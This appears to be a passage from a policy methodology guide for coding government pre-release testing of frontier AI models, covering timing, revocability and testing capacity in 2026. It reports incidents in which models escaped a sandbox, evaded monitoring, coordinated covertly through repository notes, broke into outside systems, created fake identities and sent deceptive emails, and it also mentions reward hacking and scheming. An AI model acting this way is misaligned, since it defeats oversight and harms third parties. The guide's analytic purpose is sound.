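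The order also leaves it unclear when the 30 days begin. A separate clause lets a developer ask the government whether a model "under development" counts as a covered frontier model. Officials would presumably need some test results to answer, and the order sets no time limit for that stage. A government could therefore learn something about a model before the 30 days start. A coder should look for evidence of this early contact but not assume it, because the order only makes it possible.

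An earlier draft of the order gave the government more time. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed the signing that day, saying it "gets in the way". Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, reported for CNN that one version allowed up to 90 days of review before launch, and that some companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days. *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP story in Gulf News, also gives both figures and attributes the 14-day figure to The Information and other outlets.

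The draft's 90 days and the signed order's 30 days may end at different points, so the government did not necessarily lose 60 days. Both news reports describe the draft's period as running to launch or public release, while the signed order's period runs to the release to trusted partners. If the reporters were precise, the difference depends on how long the partners have the model before the public does. With a 30-day partner stage, the government's access would start 60 days before public release instead of 90. If the reporters used "public release" loosely and both periods end at the partner release, the cut was from 90 days to 30. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two periods more or less directly and called the shorter one a minor win for the technology industry. Scenario writers who use the draft as an alternative history should check the leaked text for when the 90 days end.

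### What the companies were reportedly told

What is known about the framework that officials built on the order still comes mainly from people who have seen it. Companies could not scan or photograph the document at the White House meeting in early August and have since had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. Any claim about the framework's timing rules should therefore carry the label "reported".

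Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, rather than early-stage ones. Nolan (2026) heard much the same and wrote in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this was roughly the situation in July. A company that followed the advice would reach level 2 if it gave close to the full 30 days and level 1 if it gave much less, but it would not reach level 3.

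Officials had a sensible reason to prefer finished models, since the results apply to what the public will get. But by then the developer has less time to change the model and more reason not to.

A bill in Congress would make the window compulsory. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to evaluate a covered model and allow one 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The initial period is as long as the maximum that developers are invited to give under the order. A developer would generally have to wait for the review to finish and then carry out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

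### Testing windows in the record

The number of days a government had access is much harder to find out. The joint reports of 2024 mention only a "limited period", and NIST's announcement of May 2026 gives no durations for its more than 40 evaluations. Coders can therefore make only a partial entry for several prominent models.

| Model and testers | What is known about the timing | Version tested | Entry |
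|---|---|---|---|
| o1: US AISI and UK AISI, 2024 | Initial findings reached OpenAI before release | Early version with incomplete safeguards | At least 1 |
| Fable 5: American officials and UK AISI, 2026 | Work began weeks before launch | Version with safeguards | Probably 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: UK AISI, 2026 | Testers had a pre-release version; number of days unknown | Weaker safeguards than the public version, according to OpenAI | At least 1 |
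| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: UK AISI tests of July 2026 | Both models already had outside users | Key cyber safeguards off | 0 for these tests |

The last row isn't enough to code either model, because UK AISI may have had an earlier version. The level depends on a government's earliest access, so a later test never lowers it.

Durations are firmer for independent evaluators, such as METR, which spent three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI. Neither visit was a government test or a pre-release test, so neither belongs in this table, but they give some idea of what a week of work can produce. Charnock and colleagues report in their paper on embedded assessments that the investigators at OpenAI had so much material that they handed substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. UK AISI made a similar complaint about its test of o1. Coders can use such complaints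 as evidence, because a tester who reports running out of time has shown that the window was too short for that test, even if nobody discloses its length.

To fill in missing details, a coder can look for the name of the version tested in the developer's system card and for the dates of the first and last test runs in the evaluator's report. The date a government published its results can't replace the test dates. UK AISI, for example, published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra only after the model went on sale.

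### Why results from a checkpoint may not hold

Government testers examine the version they receive, but the developer may keep changing the model until release. Further training can make it more capable or fix faults that held it back, such as early o1's trouble using tools. The developer may also add filters, loosen them if they block too many harmless questions, or connect the model to new tools that let it do things it could previously only describe.

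These changes affect some findings more than others. If an early checkpoint can break into a simulated network, the released model probably can too, because developers train models to become more capable, and refusal training may hide an ability without removing it. If the checkpoint fails, that is much weaker evidence about the released model, which may be better at the task. A good result for safeguards may also stop applying, because filters that held in April may no longer be in place in May. So a coder can usually apply a finding of danger to the released model, but should record a finding of safety only for the version tested.

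Early and late tests can also reveal different behaviour, which is a good reason to do both. Scheming, for example, may be visible only in the middle of training. An early test may be better evidence of what the training has produced, although a late one better shows what customers will get.

If there isn't time to test both the checkpoint and the release version in full, the government can repeat part of the test on the release version. The repeat has to be large enough to show a change. Suppose the checkpoint solved half of a set of cyber tasks, and the testers give the release version ten similar ones. An unchanged model would solve eight or more about 5% of the time, and nine or more about 1% of the time. With ten tasks, testers can therefore detect a big jump in ability but would easily miss a rise from 50% to 60%.

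The Gottheimer bill would partly address this problem by requiring another review before a developer deploys a substantially modified model. Developers and regulators could disagree for a long time about what "substantially" means, and each extra review would take up staff time.

### What the days cost a developer

A month's delay matters because leading models are soon overtaken. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into an index of how capable models are. Suppose the median time at the top of that index is seven weeks, or 49 days. If a developer has to delay a typical leading model by 30 days while a rival keeps to its own schedule, the model would lead for only 19 days, about 61% less. A 14-day delay would leave 35 days, which helps to explain why some companies asked for 14. With a 90-day delay, the rival's better model would come out 41 days before this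 one.

But the calculation counts the whole window as extra waiting. A government can test the model while developers build filters and run their own pre-release tests. If that work would have taken 20 days anyway, a 30-day window adds only 10, and it can add nothing if access starts early enough. The reported preference for launch-ready models limits this overlap, because developers have little work left to do on them. If officials asked for an earlier version and a quick retest of the final one, they could get more time while delaying the release less.

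Waiting also harms a developer less if every leading developer waits equally long, because none falls behind the others. A developer can't count on that in a voluntary scheme. Levi and colleagues advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans, and warned customers to prepare for possible delays.

### How many models can a team test?

A long access window doesn't help a government that has too few people to use it. Suppose an institute has 12 testers who each work 44 weeks a year. They spend half their time testing new models, which comes to 264 staff-weeks a year, and the other half writing new tests, publishing results and briefing officials. Suppose also that five developers each release five models or major updates a year, 25 in all.

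| Staff-weeks per model | Models tested in a year | Share of the 25 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | All |
| 12 | 22 | 88% |
| 24 | 11 | 44% |
| 48 | 5 | 20% |

METR spent three staff-weeks at Anthropic and covered only some of the company's systems for monitoring its internal agents. If each of the four areas in Britain's founding paper needed as much work, testing one model would take 12 staff-weeks. It could easily take more, since someone has to read the long transcripts that agent tasks produce. At 24 staff-weeks per model, this institute would miss more than half of the releases even if every developer gave it 30 days of access.

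Releases also come in bunches. The 12 testers have half their time available, so they do six staff-weeks of testing each week and need 28 days for a 24-staff-week evaluation. If three models arrive on the same day and the team tests them one at a time, it finishes on days 28, 56 and 84. Under the Gottheimer bill, the first would meet the 30-day deadline and the second would need the extension. The third would miss even the extended deadline by 24 days, and its developer could release it without a finished review. Splitting the team among the three models would make all of them late.

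In scenarios where a law makes testing compulsory but the budget stays the same, the government would receive more models and have less time for each. Gottheimer has argued that outside testing organisations can't fill the gap, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. The American centre is not well placed to do so either. It has lost staff and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

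### Harm before release

The first three levels treat release as the moment that matters. That was reasonable when a model could do little harm before customers had it, but events in the summer of 2026 made the assumption hard to defend.

In July, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. They evaded OpenAI's monitoring and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. At least one of the models was unreleased. Nolan relays an account of a conference talk in which OpenAI's researchers traced the trouble back to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

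A 30-day review before release would not have helped if the developer had not yet scheduled one. Even if it had planned a release for mid-August, the review would have begun after the attack. Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests, and Meta disclosed one.

The public may not hear about every such case. According to Axios, the final framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that advanced models cause before release. A coder who finds no reported harm from an unreleased model should not conclude that it caused none.

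### The case for access before internal use

Supporters of earlier access argue that a company's own use of a model is already a kind of deployment. Its staff may let the model write code, run experiments and help to train or monitor other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model built only for such work may never undergo outside testing, because plans for a public launch usually trigger the tests. Suppose a company uses a model internally for 120 days before release and gives a government access for the last 30. For the first 90 days, no official has examined a system that may have access to the company's code and computers.

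Early findings are also more useful to the developer. Some bad behaviour comes from faulty training tasks, such as those that reward a model for fooling the program that scores its answers. A developer that learns of the fault during training can repair the task, but one that learns a week before release may only be able to add a filter. Developers check for these faults themselves, but Anthropic has acknowledged that its reviews missed some problematic tasks.

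Early access doesn't have to slow a company down much. Charnock and colleagues note that developers can offer checkpoints through the same kind of online connection as finished models, and that testing can happen during training. A cautious company could start by running the evaluators' tests on its own checkpoints. A serious incident can slow a company down much more. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

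### The objections

Earlier access to a model might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which depended on many agents working together in OpenAI's own systems, on a flaw in a sandbox and on weak monitoring. An official who tested one copy of the model through an online connection in April would probably have seen none of that. METR did find flaws in Anthropic's monitoring before they led to any known incident, but it had someone working inside the company. The attack is therefore better evidence for early access at depth level 4 than for running an ordinary test earlier.

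Even a test on the right version can miss a problem. Charnock and colleagues describe a checkpoint that Anthropic called "Hacker-Opus", which was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated tests had not detected severe misalignment in it.

Testing can itself cause harm. In its cyber tests of July 2026, UK AISI gave models internet access and turned off key safeguards. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and sent deceptive emails. The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, and it is building new network controls and real-time monitoring. A government that tests models earlier will more often work with systems that nobody understands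 well, so it needs secure facilities before it gets earlier access.

Companies also have more to lose from showing unfinished work. Training methods and training tasks are among their most valuable secrets, and a rival could learn more from them than from a finished product. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators inspect samples on the company's own devices, which would reduce the risk but not remove it. Early testing also takes more staff time. The institute with 12 testers could not keep up with 25 releases, and would fall much further behind if it had to test several checkpoints of each. It would have to choose which models to test early, perhaps only those whose developers expect a large jump in capability.

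The reported White House framework may limit internal use of models. Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review, which Nolan took to mean the developer's own staff. Even if she is right, the limit would come at the end of the period of internal use, when staff might already have relied on the model for months. It would not raise the timing code, which depends on when the government's access begins.

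If the company never releases a model, the coder should leave the number of days blank. The entry is level 3 if the government had access during training or before the company's staff began using the model. If access came later, none of the levels fits, and the coder should write "internal use only" with the date it began.

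## Coding revocability: who can end access, and how quickly

Revocability means who can end the government's access and what consequences they would face. It helps a scenario writer judge whether the government will receive the next model, while depth and timing describe access to a model it has already received. The scale runs from 0 to 3, with higher scores for access that is harder to end.

| Level | What it takes to end access | Example |
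|---|---|---|
| 0. At will | A decision or a request, with no notice and no cost that anyone could name beforehand | Anthropic and Britain, September 2026 |
| 1. Notice or visible cost | A notice period in a written agreement, or a specific loss that the party ending access could expect | OpenAI and the United States, late June 2026 |
| 2. New executive action | A formal order, regulation or licence requirement from a government | A duty to give access that rests on a presidential order |
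| 3. Legislation or a court | A new statute, or a ruling against the old one | The European Commission's power over models on the EU market |

A visible cost must be one a coder could have written down in advance, such as a lost contract or a restriction that officials had threatened. Bad publicity doesn't count because almost any withdrawal brings some, so counting it would leave level 0 empty. A memorandum with unpublished terms is coded "at most 1" because it normally creates no enforceable duty. Level 2 access can still end abruptly. Trump ended the reporting duties in Biden's Executive Order 14110 by issuing his own order on the day he took office.

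The developer, the testing government or another government with authority over the developer can have the power to end access. The coder scores each separately and uses the lower of the developer's and the other government's scores as the overall code. A testing government can nearly always stop testing if it wants to, so including its score would make the overall code 0 in almost every case. The coder records that score in a separate column because it still matters in a scenario where a new minister closes the institute.

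The notes should also say how quickly access could end, because a high level doesn't guarantee a slow process. The export letter of June 2026 was formal executive action, yet a peer told the House of Lords that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes outside evaluators using Anthropic's models through an online interface, so the company can end a test quickly by closing an account. A government that holds a copy of the weights can keep testing that model, but the developer can still refuse to send the next one.

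### The British episode of September and October 2026

Britain's access to Anthropic's models looked secure until September 2026. In April, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In June, a minister told the Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release.

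Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September with relaxed safeguards, and only approved members of its Project Glasswing could use it. Just over a week later, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model for testing before release, although similar American organisations had. This was the first known time Anthropic had left the institute out since the institute's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed the story and called it the first time ever, but Anthropic had reportedly released Claude 3 without a British test earlier in 2024.

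Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of the Financial Times report, quotes a government source who feared that the institute would stop receiving the most advanced models altogether. Some British officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the US government's request, but they had no confirmation.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, then acknowledged the gap in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that he said in the same letter that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Two leading American developers therefore treated Britain differently within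 days of each other.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official said that the companies were American and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

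In June, the same office and the White House science office had already asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. The next day, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain had worked with the United States "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether this would last, he said that anyone who relied on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

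### Separating the confirmed facts from the rest

The evidence differs for each part of the usual account of the episode, in which Washington gave an order, Anthropic obeyed it and Washington then relented. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, for example, refers to a "ban" that led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1.

| Claim | Best evidence | Status |
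|---|---|---|
| UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 before release | De Zoete's letter; Anthropic's launch announcement | Confirmed |
| UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before public release | De Zoete's letter; a Cabinet Office spokesperson | Confirmed |
| The White House asked both companies to let American testers go first | Two unnamed sources in Politico; an unnamed British official in Bloomberg | Reported, with good support |
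| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Suspicions in Whitehall; Politico's view that Anthropic appeared to have agreed | Plausible, unconfirmed |
| OpenAI withheld a model from Britain | None | Unknown |
| The United States reversed its position | The Telegraph; Narayan's announcement | Confirmed by Britain only |
| Narayan's lobbying brought the reversal | The Telegraph | Reported by one newspaper |

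According to CNA, Politico's two sources were a person familiar with the matter and the senior official. Narayan's announcement adds some on-the-record support, since a government has little reason to negotiate "to retain" something that nobody has threatened.

The link to Mythos 5.1 is weaker. The model launched more than three weeks before Politico's story, and nobody has published the date of the request. The official's remark about a policy for every new model suggests that the request came earlier, but then UK AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra needs an explanation. American testers may have finished testing that model first, or officials may have applied the policy unevenly.

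Anthropic may also have needed no separate request. CNBC had reported in August that the administration was deciding which organisations could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* notes that the White House called the arrangement voluntary and that CNBC's sources disagreed. If officials had approved only American partners for Mythos 5.1, UK AISI would have been excluded along with every other foreign organisation. This explanation fits Anthropic's statement that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access to partners at home and abroad.

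Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and Bloomberg reported that the company had given the institute no explanation. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the reversal.

The cause matters less for the coding than for the history. Anthropic could leave Britain out without notice, penalty or public reason, so its score is 0 whether or not anyone asked it to. The American government's score for British access is probably also 0, because a request seems to have been enough to exclude Britain. This second score should be labelled "reported".

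### Has access to Anthropic's models resumed?

As of early December 2026, no public evidence showed that UK AISI had received a new Anthropic model since the reversal. Narayan told reporters he was "very confident" that Britain "will be able to test" the latest generation, but that is a forecast. He also said the institute was already evaluating new models but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The request described by Politico concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had also announced Argon, with restricted access, on 30 September, so a test under way on 12 October may have come after the first outside users had the model.

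As of 17 November, UK AISI's website listed no posts about an Anthropic model newer than Mythos 5. A 23 October post examined why Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack in the July tests, but staff could have written it from saved transcripts.

This silence is weak evidence of no access, because the institute doesn't publish everything it tests. Narayan also told Parliament in January 2026 that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it receives, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The entry should be "no" for Mythos 5.1 and "unknown" for every later Anthropic model. The evidence for OpenAI is better, because the institute had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn.

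### Other interruptions, and whether they reached governments

The earlier dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was partly about what counts as a release. Google let outside users try an "experimental" version in March 2025 and made the model generally available in June. In August, Time magazine reported that about 60 British politicians had accused the company of breaking its international commitments on AI safety. Google said it had honoured them, but told Time that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the March launch. Under the timing code's definition of release, Britain had no pre-deployment access to this model.

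Nobody announced a withdrawal in that case, and the cooperation continued. UK AISI and Google DeepMind signed a new research memorandum in December 2025, and a parliamentary question the following month presupposed that the institute had tested Gemini 3 before deployment.

Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations in July 2026 after the three incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during such tests. The company said it had paused the affected evaluations while it added safeguards, The Indian Express reported. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that the British government's UK AISI was running Mythos 5 in a cyber test on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It seems that Anthropic's pause either began after that date or did not cover the institute.

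OpenAI's pause of September 2026 is harder to judge because no one has reported whether it covered outside testers. After one of its agents got around internet restrictions, the company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. If the pause covered outside testers, it would have stopped most of UK AISI's cyber tests, which need tools. The institute published findings on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, but it may have finished the tests earlier. Any interruption to the institute's testing ended in time for it to examine GPT-6.2 Astra before that model's release.

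American testers have also faced possible interruptions. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which "effectively blacklisted" the company, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), but there is no report that CAISI stopped testing its models.

| Event | Who acted | Did a government tester miss a model before release? |
|---|---|---|
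| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Google | Yes, UK AISI, by Google's reported account |
| Supply chain designation, March 2026 | The Pentagon | None reported |
| Export letter, June 2026 | The Commerce Department | No, because both models had launched, though its terms covered foreign testers |
| Halt to outside cyber tests, July 2026 | Anthropic | None reported |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic, possibly at American request | Yes, UK AISI |
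| Pause on tool use, September 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown |

On the available evidence, only two of the six interruptions here caused a government to miss a test before release, so counting every headline about a pause or a ban would overstate the loss of access. Safety pauses should also have a separate label in the notes, because a developer that stops all testing until it has fixed a fault is not singling out a government.

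### What a single withdrawal can and can't show

A developer can't take back what testers have already learned, so the Mythos 5.1 episode doesn't show that voluntary access is worthless. UK AISI published its results on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Ministers used them at once in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), dated 15 April, which warned company leaders that the new model was far better at cyber attacks than its predecessors. The companies still had that information when Britain didn't get pre-release access to a different model in September. The institute also kept its test software and its staff's experience, and it could apply both to GPT-6 Astra in the same month.

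If access is withdrawn, the institute loses a report, and its future access also becomes less valuable because each test helps it interpret the next. Much of what it publishes is a comparison with earlier models, so a gap in the series makes it harder to tell whether a jump in capability came suddenly or built up over two versions.

The opposite mistake is to treat a long run of access as proof that it is secure. A coder assessing Britain's access to Anthropic's models at the end of August 2026 would have found about two and a quarter years without a known interruption, starting with the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The rule of three gives an approximate upper limit, at 95% confidence, for the rate of an event that hasn't yet happened, by dividing three by the length of the record. Here that is 3 ÷ 2.25, or about 1.3 interruptions a year, so the record was compatible with any rate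 from zero to more than one interruption a year.

Even that calculation assumes conditions stayed the same. For most of those two years, no government had tried to stop an American company from sharing a model with the British, so the record contains little information about what happens when one does. Ministers also don't comment on individual models, so the apparently unbroken record may contain unreported gaps.

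### Estimating an interruption rate from few events

A coder can estimate the rate of interruptions from only one or two known cases, provided the estimate comes with an interval. The coder defines what counts as an interruption, divides the number of interruptions by the total time during which one could have happened, and calculates how far chance alone might have moved the result.

An interruption here means a frontier release that UK AISI could not test beforehand, even though the developer had previously given it pre-release access. Time at risk is measured in developer-years (one developer for one year). From each developer's first reported or documented pre-release test to early December 2026, there are roughly 2.7 years for Google DeepMind, 2.5 for Anthropic and 2.0 for OpenAI, or 7.2 developer-years in total. Claude 3 doesn't count as an interruption because it was released before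 Anthropic had given UK AISI any known access.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mythos 5.1 count as two interruptions in 7.2 developer-years, a rate of 0.28 per developer-year. To calculate the interval, the coder assumes that the number of interruptions follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. For an observed count of two, the 95% limits for the expected count are 0.24 and 7.22. There would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing two or more events if the expected count were 0.24, and the same chance of seeing two or fewer if it were 7.22. Dividing both limits by 7.2 gives a 95% interval of 0.03 to 1.00, or from one interruption in about 30 developer-years to one in every developer-year.

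The formula 1 − e<sup>−*r*</sup> converts an annual rate *r* into the chance that a given developer interrupts access at least once in a year. The table shows how much that chance depends on what the coder counts.

| Events counted | Rate per developer-year | 95% interval | Chance of an interruption in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Mythos 5.1 only | 0.14 | 0.004 to 0.77 | 13% (0.4% to 54%) |
| 2: with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 0.03 to 1.00 | 24% (3% to 63%) |
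| 4: with two hypothetical unreported cases | 0.56 | 0.15 to 1.42 | 43% (14% to 76%) |

The middle row is a reasonable starting point, but 24% should always appear with its interval. A coder might prefer to count models instead of years. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* says the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, and two misses against 30 tests would be about 6%. But that total doesn't separate tests before release from tests after it. The institute also evaluates models with public weights, and nobody could have refused it access to those.

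The Poisson interval is probably too narrow, for two reasons. The method treats developers as independent, but a single White House request can affect several at once. It also assumes a constant rate, although American intervention in foreign access began only in 2026. A scenario writer who expects Washington to stay involved has reason to choose a value from the upper half of the interval, and one who thinks the October reversal ended that involvement can choose a lower value.

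### Would a British law make access harder to end?

British politicians have pressed for statutory powers. In July 2025, an MP asked whether the government planned to give any to UK AISI. The government made no commitment and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In January 2026, a peer complained that promised rules for the most powerful models had stalled (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026).

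In the Lords debate of June 2026, a peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have a statutory power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister again pointed to sector regulators and to the advice the government had given companies. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

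A legal right to examine a model, unlike a power to stop a launch, would directly affect the revocability code, and the case for it is fairly strong. A developer could no longer leave Britain out by saying nothing. It would have to break the law or argue that the law did not apply, and either would produce a public record. British officials could also cite the law in negotiations with Washington. Google DeepMind would find it especially hard to avoid because it is based in London.

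Parliament would most naturally place the duty on companies that offer a model in Britain, as the EU does for its own market. That duty would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, the model that prompted the dispute, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. Parliament could instead apply the duty to any company that does business in Britain and include its unreleased models. But the developer's weights, engineers and senior managers would mostly be in the United States, where a British regulator can't search an office or seize a computer.

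A fine on the British subsidiary or a ban on sales would have some effect. But a ban would also cut off the British companies and public bodies that use the models, so a developer might doubt that ministers would impose one, particularly as members of both Houses already worry about the country's dependence on American systems.

American law is a more serious obstacle. If a British statute required Anthropic to share a new model and the US Commerce Department forbade it with a letter like the one of June 2026, the company would have to break one country's law. It obeyed the June letter within hours and would very probably obey the US government again.

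Even so, a statute would change what Washington has to do. The table scores the same relationship under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Developer | American government | Overall code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access, as in September 2026 | 0 | 0 (reported) | 0 |
| British statute, model on sale in Britain | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| British statute limited to the British market, model sold only in the United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |

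In the second row, a developer would break British law by complying with a White House request. The administration would need a formal order, which a court could review and other governments could protest. This is an improvement, although the order could still take effect within hours.

A statute could also make access shallower if a developer resented it and stopped volunteering versions with reduced safeguards. Revocability would then rise from 0 to 2 while depth fell from 2 to 1. Parliament could reduce that risk by specifying the depth of access in the statute, but the text would then become outdated quickly.

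An agreement with Washington would address the score for American models more directly. The British and American institutes signed one in April 2024 that covered joint testing and sharing access to models, but it evidently did not prevent the dispute two years later. A treaty with a notice period would be harder to set aside than an understanding between agencies. Until Britain has a treaty or a statute, its access to American models should stay at 0, even for developers that have never withheld a model.

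## Judging whether access gives the government capacity to act

The capacity code rates what a government can do with its access, on a scale from 0 to 3. The codes for legal basis, depth, timing and revocability describe only the access itself. Each entry applies to one government and one model.

| Level | Test | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Cannot test | The agency received the model but lacked the staff, computing power or clearances to test it properly | Vacant posts, complaints from testers, whole areas of risk left out |
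| 1. Can test | The agency ran tests that could have found a serious problem | A technical report, or the developer's account of the tests |
| 2. Can inform a decision | The result reached somebody able to change the model, its release or the defences against it | A dated briefing or letter, or regular meetings with the developer's engineers |
| 3. Has changed something | Somebody altered the model, a safeguard or the release, or warned possible victims, because of the result | A dated change that a party to the test connects with it |

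The coder starts at level 0 and moves up one level at a time for as long as the evidence supports it. A final score of 2 isn't necessarily a failure, because the tests may have found nothing serious enough to call for a change. The person who decides may be an engineer at the developer or a government minister, so the coder should note who made the change and whether they could have refused. If a company repairs a flaw after a government tester reports it, that shows the government has influence, but not that it could have forced the repair.

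A separate column records whether anybody other than the agency and the developer can check the result.

### Staff, computing power and clearances

The comparisons in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* and Transformer imply that UK AISI has $80 million to $90 million a year, compared with $10 million to $15 million for the American centre. These are press figures, so for a final score the coder should take budgets and technical staff numbers from the two governments' own accounts, and leave the staff field blank until both numbers are available.

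To estimate roughly what the funding gap could mean, suppose each body spends half its budget on testers who cost $300,000 a year each, including overheads. Then $10 million pays for about 17 testers, $15 million for 25, and $80 million for 133. The real numbers will differ, but on the earlier assumptions about testing loads, 17 testers could not keep up with 25 releases a year if each model needed 24 staff-weeks.

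CAISI's budget understates what the American government can do, because the centre can borrow experts through the TRAINS Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, they include specialists from the Departments of Defense and Energy, whom a small testing body would struggle to hire. But these experts have other jobs, and their agencies can call them back.

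A government's own computing power matters more when it wants to run a model itself and keep its questions secret than when its testers use the model online, where the developer's machines do most of the computing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that a shortage of advanced chips was especially acute for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which had not budgeted enough in earlier years for suitable facilities. They run most of their classified AI models on Amazon's cloud networks. A plan for classified testing is therefore weak evidence of level 1 unless the agency also has machines to run the tests on.

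Civilian testers have a similar problem. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told CNN that CAISI lacked the technical staff and computing power of the big technology companies. She thought the new agreements might help by providing more resources (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). If those resources come from the developers, CAISI can test more but also depends more on the companies it tests.

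Some of the agencies that would use the results are understaffed too. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as "in tatters". The administration has cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and proposed cutting another $700 million in its latest budget. CISA is one of three agencies responsible for the classified tests under Executive Order 14409, and it also helps protect the infrastructure that a dangerous model might attack.

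### CAISI and the NSA after Executive Order 14409

CAISI manages the voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for several kinds of danger, while the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) applies the order's classified cyber threshold. The signed order lists the Commerce Secretary among the officials to consult, which the rejected May draft did not, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). CAISI's parent department is therefore consulted, but the NSA makes the decision.

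In practice the two jobs overlap. The Wall Street Journal's report of 9 June, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, described a dispute inside the administration. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and they blamed National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross for taking more control of that work. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted security to count for more in evaluations. OpenAI and other companies were urging officials to preserve CAISI's power. A White House national security memo from the week before named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI.

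The NSA also wants access to more models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an event in Maryland on 27 August that the agency was talking to developers about access to "all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). He did not confirm that any developer had given the agency an unreleased model, or say whether the voluntary process was fully running (ExecutiveGov, 2026, *Tim Kosiba*). A coder who treated these talks as access could easily give the NSA too high a score.

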